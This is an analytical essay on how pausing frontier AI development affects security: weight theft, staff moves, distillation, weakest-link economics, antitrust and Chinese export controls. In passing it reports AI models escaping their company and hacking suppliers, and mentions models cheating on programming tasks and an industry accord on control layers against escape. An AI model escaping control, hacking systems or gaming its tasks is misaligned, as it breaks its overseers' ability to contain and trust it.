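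Stealing an AI model's weights could shorten a lead by much more than Fuchs and Hall's spying did. They passed on knowledge, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb, so their spying was more like a leak of algorithmic insights.

The comparison also can't test the magnet argument, because the Manhattan Project never paused. Soviet spying began early in the race. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* recounts that an informant alerted the Soviets within days of Britain's secret 1941 decision to begin research on a bomb. The Soviet Union was also a wartime ally for most of the project, which probably made it easier for Fuchs and Hall to justify helping it. Few American engineers are likely to see China as an ally.

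The spies' motive applies better to AI. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that some of the spies wanted a balance of power because they feared a Western preventive war. The West never launched one, but the spies couldn't know that in advance. Employees of a paused AI company might similarly fear what it would do with its model, and its managers' promises might not reassure them.

The case also shows how long an insider can stay hidden. British and American authorities began to suspect Fuchs only in mid-1949, after codebreakers decoded wartime cables to Moscow, according to The New York Review of Books. In the mid-1990s, the public learned about Hall from the same set of decoded messages, as Pruitt recounts.

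Since beliefs are hard to detect, it helps to give fewer people access. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people across the leading labs could see the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at a given lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is 86%, but with 50 it is 5%. A pause gives a company an opportunity to cut access, because people who were building the next model no longer need the current one. It would have to do this carefully, since staff who lost their work and their access together might become resentful.

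### What would settle the question

No leading developer has yet paused for long enough to test the magnet argument. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by only about 9% in that time, so even a complete halt would hardly have changed how up to date a stolen copy was. Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks, during which time horizons would grow by about 30%. Neither company has published figures on whether attempts to steal its weights increased.

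For now, the claim that a stolen copy stays level with a paused leader for longer is well supported, because a pause by definition stops the leader from advancing. Whether more thefts would succeed is much less certain, because that depends on how many attempts attackers make and how often they work.

The developer in the earlier example, with a nine-month lead and a theft rate of 10% a month, has an average of 5.9 usable months. If a pause tripled the number of attempts and changed nothing else, the rate would rise to about 30% and the average would fall to 3.1 months. If better protection also made each attempt a third as likely to succeed, the rate would stay at about 10%. If attempts only doubled and each was a quarter as likely to succeed, the rate would fall to 5% and the average would rise to 7.2 months.

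A pause seems most likely to turn out well for security if only a small team works with a few well-guarded copies of the model, and least likely if customers or thousands of AI researchers keep using it. Developers could test this by recording attempts to reach their weights before, during and after each pause, and sharing the figures with a government agency that also tracks foreign spying. They would not detect the most skilled intruders, but the figures could show whether announcing a pause brings more attacks.

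## How know-how, staff and research insights leak during a slowdown

A developer can lose its lead even if nobody steals its model weights. A rival can hire one of its engineers or read one of its research papers, and either can help the rival train an equally good model of its own. A log of attempts to steal the weights wouldn't show either event.

How quickly that happens depends on how long the developer's methods stay secret and how long a rival then needs to use them. If a method stays secret for *s* months and a rival takes *u* months to train a model with it, then

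lead from secret methods = *s* + *u*

If the developer keeps its methods secret for six months and a rival then needs three months to train a model with them, the developer is nine months ahead. If somebody passes on each method a month after its discovery, the lead falls to four months, and stronger protection for the weights won't restore it. Having more chips than the rival would give the developer some further advantage.

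A developer that pauses stops finding new methods. If each method stays secret for six months, then six months into the pause a rival would know everything the developer knew at the start.

### Documents and code

Stolen documents and code can get an advance to a rival within a day, because a thief can copy them in minutes and the rival's engineers can start reading at once. The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, the Google engineer in Thiergart's example. According to The Wire China, Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022 and that same month had a video call with the chairman of a Chinese startup that was looking for a chief technology officer.

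Ding took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI. He took designs for computing infrastructure rather than a model or its weights.

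Google's security staff noticed 66 of the uploaded files in early December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, raising money for his own company. An intern in California was swiping his badge to make him appear to be at work. Google discovered the rest only in late December, after an outsider reported a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his home the day before he was due to fly back to China.

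In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

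Ding's case is better evidence of slow detection than of damage to Google's lead. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, and an expert witness for the defence thought it implausible that anybody could rebuild Google's system from them. But the trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and it still went unnoticed for twice as long as a nine-month pause. This was partly because Ding pasted text into Apple Notes, which removed the author names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software looked for.

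Secrets also leak when hackers break into labs or their suppliers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described how an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner also mentioned a recent breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor without having to get past any AI developer's defences.

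During a slowdown, stolen documents stay useful longer because the developer replaces its methods less often. Its security staff also have more time to search old logs for uploads like Ding's, although they can't recover what was already taken.

### Researchers who change employers

In August 2022 the startup's chairman asked Ding whether confidentiality rules covered one of Google's internal libraries. Ding replied that they covered the documents, but not what somebody knew after leaving the job. That overstates what the law allows, since people can't use a trade secret just because they have memorised it. But a company would find it hard to prove that a former employee had used one from memory.

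A new employee can explain a method on the first day, though the employer may need months to put it to use. Some knowledge doesn't transfer well. After one of Ding's job interviews, a recruiter relayed feedback that Google engineers may struggle elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure.

Data on how often researchers move come mainly from recruitment analysts. Fortune (2025) reported the investment firm SignalFire's retention figures for employees hired over the previous two years. Fortune (2026) reported the data firm Zeki's figures on hires and departures among research and advanced engineering staff. The third column below is a rough calculation from SignalFire's figures. The calculation assumes that they show the share of people still at the company after two years and that people leave at a steady rate.

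| Company | Retention of recent hires | Expected departures in nine months among 50 people who know a method | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 4 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 4 to 5 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 7 | 5.7 (2025) |

A company can therefore expect several people who know an important method to leave during a nine-month pause, even if only 50 people know it. The last column is a weaker measure of leaks, because a company that hires quickly can have a high ratio and still lose many people. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so it has fallen considerably since then.

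Many of those who leave go to direct competitors. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, a list compiled from press reports, shows 51 moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 2026, 14 of them from OpenAI to Meta. One researcher on the list left the startup Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026 and joined Google DeepMind in August. The press mostly covers well-known researchers, so the true number of moves is probably much higher.

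These moves mainly carry knowledge between American companies. Chinese developers don't compete for the same talent, as Fortune (2026) noted in a report on the departures from Thinking Machines. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

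Staff moves are a bigger threat to a company that pauses alone than to a national slowdown. The company's capability researchers would have less to do, and its competitors would be eager to hire them. If every American company slowed down together, researchers who switched companies would have less chance to keep building, and the remaining danger would come from the few who went abroad.

### Published research and conversation

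A published method reaches every rival on the same day, but rivals often need much less than a full description. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer shows that something is possible, others put far more effort into doing it too.

The best evidence on how long an insight stays exclusive comes from two cases. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, several other developers released their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power.

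In both cases, the time is counted from the model's release, but its developer may have known the method for months before that. Both were also famous successes that many people wanted to copy, so a minor training trick might stay secret for longer. As a rough guide, a major insight seems to stay secret for less than a year once outsiders know what it can do.

A rival still has to make the method work. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. It also points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could simply copy American methods, they would need far fewer experiments.

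A developer that releases nothing during a pause gives rivals fewer hints. But if it says it paused because of a dangerous new model, rivals learn that a breakthrough exists. The paused developer can also keep learning from rivals, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish many of their methods.

Researchers can share an insight in conversation as quickly as in a paper, and even a short remark can be valuable. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a method that halves the computing power needed equals seven to eight months of ordinary progress. Researchers certainly gossip, but nobody has measured how much this helps rivals, so the evidence for this channel is the weakest. A slowdown could increase such talk, because safety researchers at different companies would have more reason to compare their work.

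### Distillation from released models

A rival can start collecting a model's answers on the day the model goes on sale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. An honest programmer could easily reach that number, so a limit on each account's use wouldn't have stopped the collection.

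The US government has since made broader accusations. In April the White House accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

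The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. Kimi K3 came out about five weeks after Fable 5, so Fable 5's answers could only have helped with the last stages of K3's training. Distillation is fast, but it can't replace the rest of the work of training a model.

Anthropic makes the strongest claims about the effect of distillation. In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The company thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that also depends on tighter chip controls, so the estimate doesn't show what stopping distillation alone would achieve. Anthropic also says Chinese developers have world-class talent.

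Anthropic would profit from such measures because Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to its products. In the July post, Amodei denied wanting to ban Chinese models with downloadable weights and said that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't make the company wrong.

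Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open model Olmo, doubts that distillation is crucial. He pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, too few to matter much. The other two companies might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But the best models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which another model's answers can't replace the model's own.

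Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers stay close to American ones. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay, argues that losing access to American models wouldn't greatly hamper them. According to the technology blog Interconnected, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent Chinese developers more than the big technology companies.

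Epoch AI's position falls between the two sides. It estimates that distillation could let a developer match a stronger model across a broad range of tasks with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. That would narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers without closing it. A copy that is too small loses much of the original's ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, while a version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

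There is therefore strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale, but not that they depend on it. The agencies' advisory, as reported, is mostly about how many questions the companies asked and how they avoided detection. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos also makes the strongest version of its claim harder to accept, because only selected partners had access to Mythos. Zhipu may have learned from Anthropic's public models instead, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

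A slowdown limits what rivals can gain from distillation if the developer keeps its newest model private. They can still distill the older models it sells, but this helps them less as their own models catch up. The AI Futures Project's simplest rule, which would reserve all computing power for customers, would not prevent this. Access might even become cheaper for rivals posing as customers if companies had more computing power to sell.

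### Whether to publish safety research

Safety researchers would produce much of the new knowledge during a slowdown, and companies would have to decide how much of it to share. If a company publishes a better way of keeping models under control, a rival that refuses to slow down can use it, which makes everyone safer. But the same research may help the rival build a stronger model. For example, a method for catching a model that cheats on programming tasks could also help train a model to program better.

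Keeping the work secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't find mistakes in research they haven't seen, and they can't tell whether a company that says it is working on safety is actually making its models more capable. This matters most when the company wants to use that research to justify ending its pause.

The AI Futures Project mostly favours publishing research, so that companies gain little by passing off capability research as safety work. It would start by reserving only 5% of computing power for safety, which would be tolerable even if companies spent it all on making models stronger. If that worked, the share could rise to the 25% in its plan.

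There would be an exception for code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold other material. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any progress in capabilities. Without exceptions, companies might avoid using their newest methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, and the research would then show only how to make outdated models safe.

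Even with these exceptions, some capability research would leak. The project's forecasts assume that spending 25% on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities directly. Its plan leaves only 5% for capability research, so about half of the remaining effort to improve models would come from safety work, much of which would be public.

How much of its lead a developer loses by publishing depends on what would have leaked anyway. Suppose a paper would save a rival two months, but there is a 70% chance the rival would soon have learned the method some other way. Publishing it then shortens the developer's lead by about two and a half weeks on average. The loss is larger for a developer with strong security, because the rival would have learned less without the paper. A company with poor security loses little by publishing its safety research and may gain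 a great deal from outside criticism.

Toner lists information that would help the public and rarely reveal trade secrets, including test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, why it thinks its precautions are sufficient, and how far AI is automating its research. A company could publish most of this throughout a slowdown. For more sensitive work, an auditor could check the details on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. This protects secrets better than publication, but far fewer people can look for mistakes.

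### Remedies and their side effects

Developers can limit distillation by restricting what customers see. Several already hide a model's full reasoning, which would be valuable training data. The September advisory recommended that companies improve detection, change the answers they give suspicious users, and share intelligence with each other. Toner reports that companies' lawyers discourage such sharing for fear of competition law, and wants the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows.

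Lambert thinks blocking distillation completely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that rivals can also learn from strong models with downloadable weights. During a pause, restrictions on older models would become less useful as these downloadable models caught up. The restrictions also affect academics who study the models and customers whom a company wrongly suspects of distillation. Keeping a new model private is more effective, but outside safety researchers then can't study it unless the company gives them special access.

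Companies can also make it harder for staff to take what they know to a competitor. Non-compete terms ban staff from joining a rival for a set time, but California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most such terms. Companies can instead pay departing researchers to stay away from rivals for a period. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so nine months' paid leave would cost about $260,000 per person. Senior researchers would cost far more, but even that could be cheap if it kept an important method secret for the length of a pause.

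The drawback is that safety researchers on leave aren't doing the safety research that the pause is for. Companies could let them move immediately to a government agency, a university or an independent evaluator, as long as the researchers kept the company's methods confidential. That exception wouldn't help researchers who wanted to do safety work at another frontier developer, and frontier developers have most of the best models.

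Dividing research into compartments reduces how much any one person can reveal. It might have limited Ding's theft, since his job gave him access to much of what he copied. Toner also wants the law to let companies vet and monitor people with access to the most sensitive secrets, which some states' employment laws may discourage. Toner warns against broad measures aimed at foreigners, on whom American AI companies depend heavily.

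Compartments make safety work harder because a researcher may need to see several projects to understand how a model came to behave badly. They also make it harder for employees to tell whether their company is keeping its promise to pause. A small safety team and any embedded evaluators would need access across compartments, which would add some risk of leaks.

Strict secrecy could silence people like Jacob Coxon, who warned the public without revealing technical secrets. A former employee who depends on a company for nine months' pay may hesitate to criticise it, even if the contract permits criticism. Toner notes that existing American whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. She supports the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Companies could also write contracts that let staff discuss dangers publicly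 and report them to regulators without losing pay, as long as they don't reveal weights, code or training methods.

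## Security when several developers slow down together

A company that guards its model weights well can still lose the benefit of a joint slowdown if another participant guards an equally good model badly. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer analysed goods whose supply depends on the smallest contribution rather than the total. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer security and compares it to a city wall, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point does.

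### How a shared limit gives thieves more targets

In a race, if the least protected developer is a year behind the leader, a thief who robs it gets a model that is a year behind. Under a shared capability limit, the leader stops and the others catch up, until every member has a model of about the same strength. The thief can then ignore the well-protected developers, because the least protected one has a model about as strong as theirs.

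Risks of theft combine across companies as they do across months. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the companies' yearly risks, and these are independent, then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The yearly risks in this table are assumptions.

| Developers with a model at the limit | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One, with a 5% risk | 5% |
| Five, each with a 5% risk | 23% |
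| Four with a 5% risk and one with 40% | 51% |
| Four with a 2.5% risk and one with 40% | 46% |
| Four with a 5% risk and one with 20% | 35% |
| Twenty-four, each with a 5% risk | 71% |

One careless company more than doubles the risk to a group of five. Halving that company's risk reduces the group's risk about three times as much as halving the risk at all four others. Even if the other four had perfect security, the group's risk would still be 40%. The last row matters for Plan A, under which dozens of companies would reach the frontier.

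The formula assumes that each company's risk stays the same whatever the others do. A thief who can choose a target will concentrate on the careless company, which raises its risk and lowers everyone else's. In the extreme case, which Hirshleifer analysed, extra security at the other four makes no difference.

### Suppliers, evaluators and officials

The companies' risks are linked because they buy from many of the same suppliers. They rent computing power from a few cloud providers, use the same brands of chip and run much of the same software. The breach at the data supplier Mercor shows how one break-in can affect many companies. OpenAI's models hacked two suppliers to other AI developers, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, when they escaped in July, though Axios does not report that the models took any other developer's secrets.

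If five companies each had an independent 5% risk of losing their weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%, and the chance of all five losing their weights in the same year would be about one in 3.2 million. If all of that risk came from one shared cloud provider, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 5%, but a single break-in would expose all five companies. For a slowdown, the lower chance of any theft matters more, because a thief who needs only one model gains little from the other four. However, a provider with five frontier models in its data centres is a much more attractive target than any one of its customers, so its risk probably wouldn't stay at 5%.

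Anyone else with access to the weights adds to the risk. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that embedded evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Contractors often have similar access, and governments may have some too. In September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, urged Trump to release his administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The letter described the framework as a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. While the framework was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials would only query the models or would receive copies of the weights, which would give thieves another place to steal them from.

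If each of the five companies gives access to three outside organisations of its own, and each organisation adds a 1% yearly risk, the group's risk rises from 23% to 33%. If the same three organisations serve all five companies, it rises only to 25%, though a break-in at one of them could again expose everybody. An evaluator can also reduce risk by finding weaknesses. An evaluator that adds a 1% risk is worth having if it helps the company cut its own risk from 5% to below about 4%.

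### Why companies spend too little on security

A company pays the full cost of its own security but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose five companies slow down together, and a theft from any one of them would cost each company $10 billion and the public another $50 billion. One company could spend $1 billion to reduce the group's risk of theft by five percentage points. This would save the five companies and the public $5 billion on average, but only $0.5 billion of that would go to the company that spent the money, so it has no commercial reason to do so.

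A shared limit may make this worse, because a company has less to lose from the theft of its model when four competitors have models just as good than when it has the only model at the frontier.

Varian's analysis shows how the least motivated company can set the level for everyone. Suppose that *x* units of effort leave a chance of theft of e^(−*x*), that a theft would cost the company *v*, and that each unit of effort costs it *c*. The company stops adding effort when

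remaining chance of theft = *c* / *v*

If a unit of effort costs $5 billion, a company that would lose $100 billion from a theft stops adding security when the chance of theft falls to 5%, and one that would lose only $12.5 billion stops at 40%. In the pure weakest-link case, the first company has no reason to do better than 40%, because the thief would go to the other one. If the two companies minimized their combined costs and losses, they would stop at 10/112.5, or about 9%. Counting another $100 billion in harm to the public would bring the best level below 5%.

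The same analysis is more hopeful when all the companies have the same costs and the same amount to lose, and nobody outside the group is harmed. Each company's best choice is then also the best for the group. No company can leave the work to the others, because its own neglect would expose everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the general idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As they expected, people left the least to others when the smallest contribution decided the outcome, and the most when only the largest counted.

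But the participants in those experiments contributed one after another, while AI companies can't see how well their competitors protect their weights. If each company expects the others to be careless, it makes sense for it to be careless too, and they may all stay careless even though they would prefer to improve together. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* found that when participants know only their own costs, even the best outcome they can reach is inefficient. A company that improves alone may also lose ground to its competitors, although AI Lab Watch notes that a very secure company might become the US government's preferred partner.

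### What the companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

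1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers specifically covers the theft of weights. The accord deals instead with models that escape from a company, which is understandable after the summer's incidents. The employees' statement in July had set no standard for protecting weights either.

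The accord also does not address the weakest-link problem. Under it, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. That wording gives no member a duty to help a careless one improve, or the right to exclude it. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

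The agreement could still improve security. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and at those meetings they could set a minimum level of protection for weights. The outside auditors could then check that companies meet it. Nvidia's signature helps because the company supplies chips to many of the other signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which run data centres for leading developers, did not sign, so a minimum that applied only to signatories would not cover some of the machines that hold the weights.

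### What competition law allows

American competition law doesn't stop a company from improving its own security or slowing down by itself, but agreements between competitors can raise legal problems. An agreement on how to protect weights should be fairly easy to defend, because customers lose little from it. An agreement to limit how capable models become is riskier, because it looks like competitors are jointly holding back a better product. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a September lawsuit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

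The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned whether the companies were sincere in asking for both more safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

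The companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work on security together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman has also said that OpenAI doesn't have to wait for an exemption to address safety. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. According to ProMarket, the department issued several of these letters quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate. A letter makes a government lawsuit much less likely but doesn't rule one out.

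Companies have little official guidance beyond that. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of its term, and the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. State attorneys general, who can bring their own cases, want regulators to assess each information-sharing arrangement as a whole instead of declaring some types safe in advance, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

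This uncertainty may already limit what companies show each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only publicly released ones. An analysis cited by ICLE, a law and economics think tank, suggested that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from including unreleased models. A joint security programme would have to cover unreleased models because they are the most worth stealing.

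### China protects its labs too

Chinese officials worry about losing their own technology, though most American discussion of theft assumes that China is the thief. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about possibly restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. They had not settled the details, and it was unclear whether the restrictions would take effect.

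By May, China already required top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes a proposal to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the best Chinese models while still letting them use the models online. In October the government published draft export controls on 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

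These measures show that Beijing fears leaks, but none of the reports describes Americans stealing Chinese weights. For years Americans had little reason to steal them, since Chinese developers released many of their best models for anyone to download. If those developers keep their strongest models private, foreign spies will have more to gain from stealing them.

Whether the US benefits from better security in China depends on who the thief is. If both countries stop at a shared capability limit, a criminal group or a third country could steal an equally capable model from either. Suppose five American developers have a combined 23% risk of theft each year and five Chinese developers have a combined 51% risk. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then 62%, with most of the risk coming from the Chinese developers. The US would have good reason to want Chinese weights better protected,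 just as China would want better American security if American developers were the less secure group.

The two countries' interests are less compatible when they are securing their labs against each other. Secrecy makes it harder for each to judge the other's progress and easier for either to hide cheating. Travel restrictions reduce contact between researchers who might otherwise work together on safety. Each country therefore gains most when the other makes its model weights hard to copy but still lets inspectors see how many chips it has and how it is using them.

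The two governments could share advice on protecting weights without revealing the weights, but that seems unlikely soon. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal in October, and he announced "joint guardrails" in November without giving details about security.

### Raising the lowest level of security

The table starts from the group in which four developers each have a 5% yearly risk and one has a 40% risk, for a combined risk of 51%. The effects of each remedy are also assumptions.

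| Remedy | Assumed effect | Risk afterwards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum with outside testing | The careless company's risk drops to 5% | 23% | Slower research, and testers who need access |
| Admission only for companies that meet the minimum | The careless company leaves | 19% among the remaining members | The excluded company may keep building |
| One shared site for the strongest weights | The site has a 5% risk | 5% | Control of the best AI in very few hands |
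| Government help | Every company's risk falls by half | 28% | Officials gain access and influence |

A common minimum level of security deals with the problem most directly. Varian favors a rule that sets a required level of care and makes only companies below it pay for losses. Each company then has a reason to meet that level as long as the others do. He shows that it isn't enough to make the company that caused a failure pay for everyone's losses, because a company that expects full compensation has little reason to protect itself.

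Lawsuits would be a poor way to enforce such a rule for AI, since a theft can stay hidden for years and the damage may exceed what a company can pay. Regular tests would work better. Independent specialists could try to steal each company's weights and tell the other members only whether they succeeded. Members would then know something about each other's security without learning the details. But companies might do just enough to pass, so the testers would need to make their attacks harder as real attackers improved.

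Excluding a careless company protects the agreement only if that company doesn't have a model as good as the members' models. If it does, a thief can still steal it, and the overall risk stays at 51%. If the company keeps advancing, the members have also lost control over a competitor. They could instead base each company's capability limit on its security, so that a thief who robs the least protected company gets a weaker model. Governments would have to enforce that limit on companies that refused to join.

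Either version would be expensive for small companies. If the largest developers wrote the standard, they could set it at a level only they could afford, which is what the administration's "moat-digging" complaint is about. A regulator or another body without a stake in the market would be better placed to write it, and could help smaller companies pay for the tests.

In theory, keeping the strongest weights at a single site reduces the risk the most. Researchers from every member company could use the model there without taking a copy. But attackers would concentrate on the site, and it would be safer than five companies that each met the common minimum only if its risk stayed below 23%. A single act of sabotage could also affect everyone's safety research.

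The greater objection is that whoever ran the site would control the most capable AI in the world. They could secretly use it for their own ends, and no competitor would have an equally strong model to detect or resist this. The members could make abuse harder by requiring several organisations to approve each use. But each of those organisations would need people with access, which would bring back some of the risk the site was meant to remove.

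Government help could reduce every company's risk without moving the weights. In April the White House promised more information sharing between American developers and more help in detecting distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Governments could also pay for security that benefits everyone. In the earlier example, a company would gain only $0.5 billion from spending $1 billion, so a grant of slightly more than half the cost would make the spending worthwhile for the company. The public's benefit would still far exceed the grant.

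Government help tends to come with government control. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable and Mythos models. According to The Straits Times, the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The administration lifted the export controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards. A government that can switch off a company's best models to protect them could also use that power for political reasons.

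A common minimum security standard is politically easier than a shared site, because several companies keep strong models and can check one another's claims. It also achieves most of what admission rules would, without excluding any developer from the agreement. Members would need to have it in place before the slower developers reach the shared limit, since each one that gets there with weak security gives thieves another place to steal a model at that limit.

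## Whether a theft would end a slowdown

A developer that loses a copy of its model to theft still has the original, its staff and its chips, and it may have good reasons to continue its slowdown, even though the usable-lead formula treats the theft as the end of its lead. Whether it has such reasons depends largely on how fast the thief can advance, whether the developer knows about the theft, and why it slowed down.

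### A fictional theft

The most detailed account of such a theft is a scenario, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, an American company, OpenBrain, goes through an intelligence explosion with a Chinese company, DeepCent, close behind. A scenario can't be evidence of what would happen, but this one gives numbers for its assumptions, so readers can check them.

In mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

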